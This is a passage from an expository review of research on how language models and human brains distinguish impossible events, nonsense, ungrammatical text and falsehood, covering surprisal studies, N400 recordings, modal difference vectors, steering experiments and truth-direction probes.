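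| The car was given a parking ticket by the … | Possible? | Typical? | Related to cars and parking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| warden | yes | yes | yes |
| driver | yes | no | yes |
| explorer | yes | no | no |
| brake | no | no | yes |
| spoon | no | no | no |

The comparison between "explorer" and "brake" is the critical one, because relatedness favours the nonsensical word and possibility favours the other.

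The researchers tested 40 base models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on about 150 English pairs for each comparison. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The results for two of the models, and the range across all 40, were:

| Possible ending | Nonsensical ending | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | All 40 models |
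|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and related | Unrelated | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |
| Typical and related | Related | 98% | 94% | 86–98% |
| Atypical but related | Unrelated | 95% | 97% | 87–99% |
| Atypical but related | Related | 76% | 73% | 69–79% |
| Atypical and unrelated | Unrelated | 79% | 75% | 68–85% |
| Atypical and unrelated | Related | 31% | 17% | 17–43% |

Models were almost perfect when typicality and relatedness both favored the right answer. When relatedness was equal, they still did clearly better than chance, so possibility or typicality had some effect of its own. On the critical comparison in the last row, every model scored below chance. Gemma 2 gave the nonsensical sentence the higher probability in 83% of the pairs. In Mandarin, with 57 pairs and 25 suitable models, scores on the same comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

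The experiments with the 70 openings used the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and its average surprisals there followed the expected order. The same model therefore produces both results, depending on the choice of words.

A further analysis of the English pairs measured the relatedness of two words by their tendency to occur in the same documents, and typicality by how plausible people found each sentence. Each property affected the models' choices even after the analysis controlled for the other. The models were also more likely to choose a common word, whether or not it made sense.

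Larger models and longer training didn't solve the problem. The researchers followed Pythia, a family of models available in many sizes, with saved copies from throughout training. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters improved from 76% to 93% when a typical, related ending competed with a related but nonsensical one. On the critical comparison, it fell from 37% to 28%. A related word is usually a good guess in ordinary text, and a model that learns this more thoroughly will do worse on sentences written to exploit it. The largest of the 40 models is small by 2026 standards, so current models may do better, but these results don't suggest that size alone would help.

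Relatedness may also have contributed to the ordering of the four classes. Fire, like ice and snow, is related to temperature, but yesterday is not. The analysis of the 70 openings adjusted for how common each ending was, but not for how closely it related to the opening, so some of the gap between impossible and inconceivable endings could reflect relatedness rather than sense. For particular phrases, the opposite is also possible. Only a new analysis of the same materials could show how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for relatedness.

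### Nonsense and ungrammatical word order

In the experiments with the 70 openings, ungrammatical endings were more surprising than nonsensical ones. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, found the reverse. They use "impossible language" to mean strings that break the grammatical rules of a particular language, here English, whereas Chomsky and his co-authors were writing about whole languages with rules that people could not naturally learn.

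Leivada and colleagues started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the last two words of each in four ways:

| Ending | Kind of change | Predicted increase in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | A less common phrase | low |
| cold tears | Odd but possible, since tears are drinkable | low, but above "cold beer" |
| cold laptops | Semantically odd, since laptops are not drinkable | medium |
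| water cold | Ungrammatical | high |

The predictions are what one would expect if low probability were mainly a sign of bad grammar. The tests covered eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including base models and models further trained as assistants.

All eight models assigned higher surprisal to the semantically odd sentences than to the ungrammatical ones. The average difference ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 bits, making the odd sentences roughly 5 to 27 times less probable. Sentences like the one about cold tears did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven of the models, but they had higher surprisal in the eighth, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The surprisals for the different kinds of sentence also overlapped a great deal.

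The two sets of experiments used different grammatical errors, which probably explains why they disagree. When "chilling a drink using" is followed by "at" and a full stop, the reader can't tell what the writer meant. "A glass of water cold" contains all the expected words, and its meaning is clear. On the account that divides a string's probability between its message and its form, "water cold" gets most of its probability from people who meant to write "cold water", while hardly anyone means to write "cold laptops". Even a model that knows the grammar would then give "water cold" a higher probability than "cold laptops", so this result doesn't show that the models lack knowledge of grammar.

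Leivada and colleagues liken testing grammar with surprisal to judging a dish by a diner's expression. If every dish is either well seasoned or too salty, a grimace reliably means too much salt, but if some dishes have too much oregano, it shows only that something is wrong. The comparison also applies to surprisal as a test of nonsense.

Their results have limits, some of which they point out. The models had learned from text in several languages, and Spanish puts most adjectives after the noun, which may have made "water cold" less surprising than a purely English error would be. The experiments also included only one kind of grammatical error. The semantically odd sentences vary in how hard they are to interpret. A glass of laptops is physically absurd, but a reader could picture very small laptops, while "a luxurious toothache", from another sentence in the set, is harder to make sense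 of.

Leivada and colleagues describe the probabilities as internal representations, but probabilities are a model's outputs, so the experiments did not examine its hidden states. Leivada and colleagues take a middle position on the claim by Chomsky and his co-authors that such programs cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. The models gave lower probabilities to flawed sentences, but in the researchers' view this shows that those sentences matched the training text poorly, not that the models understood what was wrong.

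### Ordinary falsehoods and Dutch trains

None of these experiments tested language models on ordinary falsehoods, such as "Riga is located in Estonia", which break no law of nature. The 70 phrases are not statements, so they are neither true nor false. If someone claimed to have chilled a drink using snow, the claim might well be true although the event is improbable, and someone who claimed to have used ice might be lying. A model that ranked the four classes perfectly could still be unable to tell true statements from false ones.

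Neuroscientists in the Dutch city of Nijmegen compared ordinary falsehoods with nonsense in 2004, using human readers. Their Dutch participants read sentences such as these, one word at a time:

| Sentence | Kind |
|---|---|
| The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded | true |
| The Dutch trains are white and very crowded | false |
| The Dutch trains are sour and very crowded | senseless |

People in the Netherlands know that their trains are yellow. A train could be white, so the second sentence makes sense but is false. Sourness is a property of tastes and foods, so the third sentence applies it to the wrong kind of thing.

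The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 readers. They first looked at the N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The effect began and peaked at the same time for both words and had a similar distribution across the scalp, though it was slightly larger for "sour". In a second experiment, which used a brain scanner, false and senseless sentences both increased activity in the same region of the lower left frontal lobe. The researchers concluded that readers work out what a sentence means and check it against what they know at the same time.

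The recordings also showed that fast rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, in the gamma band, became stronger after "white" but not after "sour" or "yellow". Slower theta rhythms, of 4 to 7 cycles per second, became stronger after all three words, most of all after "sour". The researchers suggested that the brain keeps a record of whether a sentence was hard to interpret because of a word's meaning or because of a fact about the world.

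Later experiments support the finding about the N400 but qualify its timing. The false and senseless versions of the original sentences contained different words, which might themselves have affected the response. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) kept the critical word the same and changed the rest of the sentence, and their results agreed with the earlier ones. Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014), in *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, used sentences in which even the correct word was hard to predict. Senseless words produced a different response from correct ones at about 200 milliseconds, before the N400. Readers may therefore start to register nonsense in some sentences earlier than the Nijmegen results suggest.

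The N400 is no better than surprisal as a measure of truth. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes an older experiment in which "A bee is not a truck" produced a larger N400 than "A bee is not an insect", although the first sentence is true and the second is false. The response depended on how closely the two nouns were related, much as the models' choice between "brake" and "explorer" did. But the N400 separates nonsense from bad grammar better than surprisal does. *Category Mistakes Electrified* reports that ungrammatical words typically do not increase the N400 and often produce a later, positive wave instead.

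False and senseless sentences can look alike in the N400, but other measurements from the same recordings differ between them. A language model might likewise give both kinds of sentence similar probabilities and still distinguish them in its hidden states, although the brain recordings are not evidence that it does. A direct test would give a model the three sentences about trains and compare both its probabilities and its hidden states.

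### Sorting single sentences

The average ordering of the four classes is evidence that language models do not assign equally low probability to all odd phrases. In GPT-2 and Llama 3, the probability of an ending depended partly on whether the event was possible and whether the phrase made sense, or on something correlated with those properties in the 70 sets of phrases. Word frequency did not explain the ordering.

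A difference between averages can be quite certain and still be of little use for sorting single phrases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 impossible endings have an average surprisal of 9.0 and 70 inconceivable ones an average of 10.3, and that the surprisals in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But the best cut-off, halfway between the averages at 9.65, would put only about 63% of the endings in the right class, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing thousands more phrases would make the averages more precise but would not reduce the overlap between the classes.

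The cut-off would also have to change from one opening to another. For example, "dragon" is likely to have a very low surprisal after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", even though dragons don't exist.

Researchers avoid this problem by comparing two endings of the same opening. As the explorer and brake examples show, the endings also need to be similar in frequency and in how closely they relate to the other words. Someone who reads a single sentence in a chatbot's answer has no matched sentence to compare it with, and to find one they would already need to know which words make sense there.

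Hidden states may sort sentences better than string probability does. Lepori and colleagues sorted pairs of sentences using modal difference vectors, which are average differences between the hidden states for two classes of event. They found that, for models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method was at least as accurate as using string probability, even when the pairs included misleadingly related words.

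## Internal directions that separate impossible events from nonsense

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, first posted in July 2025, Lepori and colleagues asked whether language models represent possibility and sense as features in their own right, or only reflect them in the probabilities they assign to text, which also depend on word frequency and relatedness.

The study covered 11 open-weight models, apparently all base models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. It started from the 70 openings with probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings, written as full sentences such as "Someone chilled a drink using fire."

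### Building a modal difference vector

Researchers can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A modal difference vector is an arrow in that space, pointing from one class of event towards another. Lepori and colleagues built one for each of the six pairs of classes. For impossible and inconceivable events, the steps are:

1. Take two sentences that differ only in their ending, such as "Someone chilled a drink using fire." and "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday."
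2. Give each sentence to the model separately and record the hidden state at the final full stop, in one layer. The full stop comes last, so its hidden state can reflect the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the numbers for the impossible sentence from those for the inconceivable one. This removes much of what the two sentences share, such as the drink.
4. Average the differences over all the pairs. This weakens whatever is peculiar to one pair, such as the heat of fire.

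If a₁ to aₙ are the hidden states for the impossible sentences and b₁ to bₙ those for the inconceivable ones, the vector is:

v = [(b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … + (bₙ − aₙ)] / n

To sort a new pair, the researchers project each sentence's hidden state onto the vector v, which means multiplying each number in the hidden state by the matching number in v and adding up the products. They classify the sentence with the higher total as the inconceivable one.

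Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the method works the same way with two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has these hidden states for two pairs:

| Opening | Impossible ending | Inconceivable ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chilled a drink using … | fire: (2, 1) | yesterday: (3, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Someone baked a cake inside … | a freezer: (5, 2) | a sigh: (8, 3) | (3, 1) |

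The average difference, (2, 2), is the modal difference vector. Suppose the model's hidden state is (6, 1) for "Someone built a bridge out of soup" and (4, 5) for "Someone built a bridge out of Tuesday". The projections are 2 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 14 for soup and 2 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 18 for Tuesday. Tuesday has the higher projection, so the method correctly picks it as the inconceivable ending.

The same figures show why the method needs pairs. The sentences about the freezer and yesterday both have a projection of 14, although the first describes an impossible event and the second an inconceivable one. No cut-off could separate them, even though the method classifies both original pairs correctly. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't mean that a single projection can identify nonsense.

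Some layers separate the classes better than others, so Lepori and colleagues used cross-validation to choose one. At each layer, they divided the pairs into five groups, built the vector from four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. They then rebuilt the vector from all the pairs at the layer with the best accuracy.

### Tests on other kinds of violation

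In the original sentences, every inconceivable ending is an abstract noun and every impossible event breaks a law of physics. A vector built from them might separate abstract words from concrete ones without representing whether a sentence makes sense. To check for this, the researchers applied the finished vectors to sentences that Goulding and colleagues (2024), Vega-Mendoza and colleagues (2021) and Kauf and colleagues (2023) had written for other studies.

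| Set | Kind of violation | Faulty sentence | Sentence without the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulding | Impossible, often for biological reasons | Someone is about to stay awake for 5 years | Someone is about to stay awake for 5 hours |
| Vega-Mendoza | An object does what only a person could do | The scientific research was funded by the microscope | The scientific research was funded by the traveler |
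| Kauf | The same, but with the words of a normal sentence swapped | The laptop bought the teacher | The teacher bought the laptop |

The researchers compared the modal difference vectors with three other methods. The first was string probability, which counts as correct if the model gives the more ordinary sentence the higher probability. The second used principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most in general text, in this case Wikipedia sentences. The third used random directions. The researchers chose the best principal components and random directions by the same cross-validation, so the choice of layer alone could not explain any advantage of the vectors.

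In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors separated every pair of classes in these sets at least as well as string probability did, and sometimes much better. According to Brown University's statement about the research, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the vectors were right about 85% of the time even for similar classes, such as improbable and impossible events.

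The microscope and traveler sentences, like the brake and explorer sentences, come from the misleading pairs used in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025). String probability again failed systematically on these pairs, while the modal difference vectors and the principal components did well. On the laptop and teacher sentences, which contain the same words, string probability did well and the principal components did not. Only the modal difference vectors were reliable on both kinds of pair.

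Building the vectors required labelled examples, while string probability used none. But labels could hardly have improved string probability, because it gives only one number per sentence. Training could at most reverse the direction of that number, and a reversal that helped with the microscope example would make the results for ordinary pairs much worse. The hidden states contain information about sense that string probability mixes with information about relatedness.

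Of the three outside sets, the Goulding set lacks inconceivable events and the other two lack impossible ones, so Lepori and colleagues tested the separation of impossible from inconceivable events only by cross-validation on the original 70 sets. The concern about abstract nouns therefore remains for that comparison. Vectors built with endings like "yesterday" and "a sigh" also separated a laptop buying a teacher from possible events, which is indirect evidence against the concern because "laptop" is not abstract. But those vectors compared inconceivable events with probable and improbable ones, so the result doesn't settle whether the vector for impossible and inconceivable events would transfer too.

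### Model size and the order of learning

The results were much weaker for the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. For these models, string probability separated probable from inconceivable events in the outside sets better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the smaller models had no single direction covering both nonsense with abstract nouns and nonsense with objects that act like people.

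This break does not show that 2 billion parameters is a natural threshold, because four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, which is older than the rest and was trained on far less text. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a different ability, the processing of incorrect answers. All five of its measurements were at chance in a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the effects first appeared in a StableLM 2 model with 1.6 billion. A size difference this small is unlikely to be the cause, and the two models also had different developers and training text. Both studies suggest that very small models may lack abilities that somewhat larger ones have, but neither shows exactly where the change occurs or why.

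Lepori and colleagues also asked which classes separate first. They looked at models of increasing size, at successive layers within a model, and at saved copies of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters from throughout its training. The order was broadly the same in all three:

1. Inconceivable events separate from all the others.
2. Probable events separate from impossible ones.
3. Probable events separate from improbable ones.
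4. Improbable events separate from impossible ones.

Impossible and inconceivable events separated before probable and impossible events did. If nonsense were just the far end of an evenly spaced scale of improbability, the opposite order would be expected, because probable and impossible events would be two steps apart and impossible and inconceivable events only one. Either the step from impossible to inconceivable is unusually large, or the models represent it partly as something other than low probability. But the researchers used only the 70 original sets for this analysis, so the early separation may also reflect how easy it is to spot an abstract noun where a verb needs a physical thing.

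Model size affected hidden states more than it affected surprisal, which ranked the four classes in the same order in small and large models. A small model can therefore give nonsense a lower average probability without having a direction that identifies new kinds of nonsense.

### Predicting where people disagree

The researchers' labels are not always obvious. Brown University gives the example of cleaning a floor with a hat, which some people might call impossible and others unlikely. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the hidden states reflect such disagreements.

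For each sentence, they computed its projections onto three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting proportions, to estimate from these three numbers what share of people had chosen each class. They always left out the sentence they wanted to predict. For sentences about what "someone is about to" do, people had only to say whether the event was possible, and the results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters included these:

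| Someone is about to … | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

String probability gave nearly the same prediction for staying awake for five hours and for five years. The vectors gave quite different predictions for the two and put five days in between, as people did. These are selected examples, but the vectors also outperformed string probability, principal components and random directions across all three collections of human judgments.

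Lepori said in Brown University's statement that when people split evenly between two answers, the models were "assigning roughly 50% probability as well". These percentages come from the logistic regression, which had learned from other sentences how to turn projections into people's answers. The result shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict human uncertainty, but not that a model would state a probability of 50% if asked.

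To interpret the vectors, the researchers compared the projections with people's ratings of the same sentences, including a collection of 2,000 short sentences. Projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated with ratings of likelihood. Projections onto the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, grammaticality and whether the sentence made sense. Projections onto the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence and how much it made them think of physical objects and places.

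Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones by trying to imagine them. Someone can picture pouring a drink over a fire to cool the drink, but has nothing to picture for "yesterday". This would also explain why people gave both classes almost the same likelihood ratings while still telling them apart. But abstract nouns are harder to picture than concrete ones, so a vector that only detected abstract nouns would show much the same correlations. A test could distinguish the two explanations by comparing inconceivable events described only in concrete words, such as a laptop buying a teacher, with matching impossible events.

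### Steering a model with the vectors

A direction might separate two classes without affecting anything the model writes. As a preliminary check, Lepori and colleagues changed the hidden states of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion while the models completed 30 new openings. At each step, they added five times a modal difference vector to the hidden states in the chosen layer. This technique is called steering. Some of Gemma's completions were:

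| Opening | No steering | Towards improbable | Towards impossible | Towards inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone measured the furniture using a … | tape measure | 3D scanner | telescope | word |
| Someone fed the child with a … | spoon | pizza | song | smile |
| Someone protected the garden with a … | fence | giant inflatable | cloud | smile |

The researchers then used the same model without steering to measure how unlikely each completion was (its surprisal). As they had predicted, surprisal in both models was lowest for unsteered completions and rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable ones.

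The effect was inconsistent. When Llama received the inconceivable vector after "Someone hit the ball with a", its completions included "bat" and "club", which are sensible. Under inconceivable steering, Gemma's completions included "team" for all four openings shown in the paper. The vector may therefore have made a few particular words more likely in any sentence, instead of promoting endings that would be nonsense in the given one. Surprisal is also a weak measure of success, because almost any strong disturbance would make a model's text more surprising. The researchers compared steering only with no steering, so they did not test whether a random vector of the same length would have a similar effect.

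### The gap between decodable and used information

Information is decodable if a researcher can read it from a model's hidden states, even if it doesn't normally affect the model's answers and so isn't used by the model. Steering can show that changing a hidden state changes an answer, but not that the model normally relies on that part of its hidden state. Removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes would give more direct evidence.

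Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 assistant models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters on maths and coding questions that have no valid answer. One question asks for cot(−540°), which is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0. Another uses the Python expression (1).startswith("1"), which produces an error because only text can start with a character, but models sometimes answered "True". This expression resembles a category mistake because it applies a text operation to a number.

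Each unanswerable question had a similar answerable partner. Du and Hu removed the 100 main directions along which answerable questions varied, then compared the average hidden states for the two kinds of question, much as one does to compute a modal difference vector. They used AUC to measure how well the resulting direction separated new questions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The average AUC was 0.939, and the lowest for any model and subject was 0.841. The hidden states therefore differed between the two kinds of question before the models wrote anything, but the models often answered the unanswerable questions anyway.

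Du and Hu first suspected that the signal might not reach the mechanism by which assistants refuse harmful requests. They found a direction for refusal by comparing 50 harmful requests with 50 harmless ones, and measured its angle to the direction for unanswerable questions. The cosine of this angle, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. This is not very surprising, since harmful requests have little in common with unanswerable questions such as a division by zero.

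In a second, more informative comparison, Du and Hu took only the unanswerable questions and compared responses that pointed out the problem with responses that answered anyway. The resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the direction for unanswerable questions across six combinations of model and subject. So the information that separates the questions is only partly related to how the models respond.

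Steering a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters along the direction for unanswerable questions made it treat 2.1% of answerable coding questions as invalid at the two lowest strengths, 12.5% at the next and 35.4% at the highest. Random directions had almost no effect. The steering experiments on impossible events lacked this comparison. Steering in the opposite direction made some models answer questions whose faults they had pointed out. A language model helped to label the responses, and the first author reviewed the uncertain cases but not every response, so the percentages may be somewhat off.

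Du and Hu conclude that the models have the signal but fail to act on it. Their evidence comes from maths and code, where formal rules let anyone check whether a valid answer exists. The signal might be weaker for senseless questions in ordinary language. Still, a confident answer to a senseless question does not by itself prove that the model's hidden states represent the question as a normal one.

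### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) found a similar gap with statements that are faulty in other ways. Lee tested the 4-billion-parameter assistant version of Gemma 3 on 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases. Each case had an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent statement on the same topic. For example, the coherent statement for "This sentence is false" was "The previous sentence is false."

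Lee asked the model to label each statement as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined, meaning that it raises a genuine conceptual question without contradicting itself. The model chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts, or 55.3%. It called 58 of them paradoxes, although only 32 were:

| Expected label | Number of prompts | Labelled "paradox" |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
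| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |

The model was better at detecting faulty statements than at identifying the type of fault, but it also labeled most coherent statements as faulty. With the three faulty labels counted as one, it correctly labeled 92.6% of the faulty statements but only 41.2% of the coherent ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is 0.67, compared with 0.50 for a model that labels everything as faulty.

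Lee then trained linear probes to separate coherent statements from faulty ones, using the hidden states just before the model's answer, and tested them only on cases left out of training. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 at the input to 0.79 at layer 18 of 34. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54. The hidden states contained more information about coherence than the model's own labels showed, although the probes had the advantage of learning from Lee's labels.

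The study is small, as Lee acknowledges. Each coherent statement was written to pair with a faulty one, so a probe could have learned some other difference between the two groups. The faults also vary. A square circle, a liar's paradox and a ship with every plank replaced have little in common beyond being puzzling, and none is a category mistake like "Riga is located in yesterday". The probe may have detected that something was wrong with a statement rather than a particular kind of fault, which would fit the model's tendency to call almost everything a paradox.

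### Kinds of event and errors of fact

Modal difference vectors compare kinds of event, so, like the surprisal experiments, they don't test ordinary falsehoods. A vector that perfectly separated possible events from impossible ones would not necessarily separate "Riga is located in Estonia" from "Riga is located in Latvia", since both describe possible situations. To find out whether models represent falsehood itself, researchers need to build a direction from statements they know to be true or false.

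The Gemma study does not fill this gap, because its probes separated coherent statements from incoherent ones. As Lee notes, a false statement may be internally coherent.

Researchers could compare falsehood with impossibility directly by training one probe to separate true statements from false ones and another to separate possible statements from impossible ones, then testing each probe on the other's statements. If each probe worked only on the kind of statement it was trained on, that would suggest that the model does not represent falsehood and impossibility simply as two points on one scale.

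## Internal directions that separate true statements from false ones

Since 2022, several research groups have looked for a truth direction, a direction in a model's hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. Most train a probe on statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France." If a model has such a direction, it represents false statements as more than improbable text. But a probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because the true statements in its training set may share some other property that the false ones lack.

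### What would count as a truth-sensitive representation

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) adopts Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern inside a network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition means that a probe's mistakes can be informative. If a model has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, a probe that reads the model correctly should classify the myth as true.

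In practice, researchers can check for a truth-sensitive representation with four tests:

| Test | What has to happen | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The direction separates true and false statements that the probe has not seen | The probe memorized its examples |
| Generalization | It also works for new topics and new forms of sentence | The direction reflects a quirk of one set of statements |
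| Independence from likelihood | It works where false statements are more probable than true ones | The direction measures how probable the text is |
| Causal use | Moving hidden states along it changes the model's verdicts | The information is present but has no effect |

### Early searches with and without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on a logical property of truth, which is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

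1. Take a yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's hidden state for each version.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the answer word itself.
4. Train a probe to give each version a number between 0 and 1, so that the two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0.

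For each question, the training minimizes this penalty:

penalty = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. It also means that the probe's outputs are not degrees of belief, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 get a penalty of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 get a penalty of 0.0001, however uncertain the model may be.

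Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's accuracy. UnifiedQA's hidden states apparently still distinguished the right answers when its outputs were wrong. The misleading prompts mostly did not affect the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model. Many of the questions, such as whether a film review was positive, also had little to do with facts about the world. GPT-J, the only model in the study that works like GPT-2 or Llama, had the lowest score, at 61.7%.

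Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements instead. They expected models to represent falsehood internally because this helps predict the text that follows, such as a correction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* bases its theory on a related pattern, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 83% for Llama 2 with 7 billion. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and prompted it to classify statements directly, its accuracy was only about 54%.

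They also compared the probe's output with string probability for some extra sentences:

| Sentence | True or false | String probability in OPT | Probe's output (1 = true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | false | about 1 in 2 million | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | true | about 1 in 34 billion | 0.62 |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | false | about 1 in 88 billion | 0.08 |
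| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | true | about 1 in 36 trillion | 0.64 |
| Kevin Durant is basketeer | true | about 1 in 1.7 quadrillion | 0.05 |

"The Earth is flat" is the most probable sentence here, presumably because it is short and people often write it, yet the probe classified it as false. The probe got the last sentence wrong, perhaps because "basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that the two measures can differ but not how often they do.

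### The difference-of-means probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used only simple statements whose truth or falsehood the models had very probably learned, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

To find where a model might store whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark gave it two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a label. They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and recorded the new hidden states. They copied these into the Chicago prompt one at a time and checked which ones pushed the answer towards "TRUE". Some of the influential hidden states were at the city's name, some were at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, and others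 were at the end of the statement, including its full stop. Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in this last group.

Their probe uses the difference between two averages:

t = (average hidden state of true statements) − (average hidden state of false statements)

The difference of means is calculated almost the same way as a modal difference vector, but with truth in place of possibility and without matched pairs. Logistic regression, the more common way to train a linear probe, looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes. If truth overlaps with another feature, that boundary may tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature, while the difference of means does not.

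In the two larger models, the probes transferred between topics that share almost no words. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model, where the hidden states for number comparisons grouped by superficial features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

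### Truth compared with likely text

In simple affirmative statements, the true version is usually the more probable one, so a probe could succeed by measuring probability. Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the logarithm of string probability in that model, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly and −1 that they move in exactly opposite directions:

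| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| The city of … is in … | 0.85 |
| The Spanish word … means … | 0.95 |
| The city of … is not in … | −0.63 |
| The Spanish word … does not mean … | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark also built a direction that separates likely text from unlikely text. An earlier 13-billion-parameter Llama model generated 10,000 passages that were not statements of fact. Each passage ended with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell the two kinds of ending apart, then tested the probes on true and false statements.

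The likelihood probes did well on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability almost coincide. They did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable. The probes trained on truth did much better overall. The models' hidden states therefore contained information about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

Internal directions that separate true statements from false ones are the most direct evidence against the claim that language models represent false statements only as unlikely ones. "Riga is not located in Latvia" is false, but a model may well assign it a higher probability than the true sentence "Riga is not located in Estonia". A direction that separates such sentences correctly must depend on something other than their probability.

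The control is imperfect because the 100th most likely token will often be odd or ungrammatical. The likelihood probes may have learned to detect such tokens, which false statements about cities don't contain. The negated statements are a better control because they are ordinary sentences in which truth and probability conflict.

### Changing a model's verdicts

To test whether the truth direction affects the models' answers, Marks and Tegmark gave the two larger models statements about Spanish words and asked them to label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction to the hidden states at the end of each false statement and subtracted it for each true one. They scaled the direction so that adding it changed the probe's output for an average false statement to its output for an average true one.

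If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is:

effect = (D for changed false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

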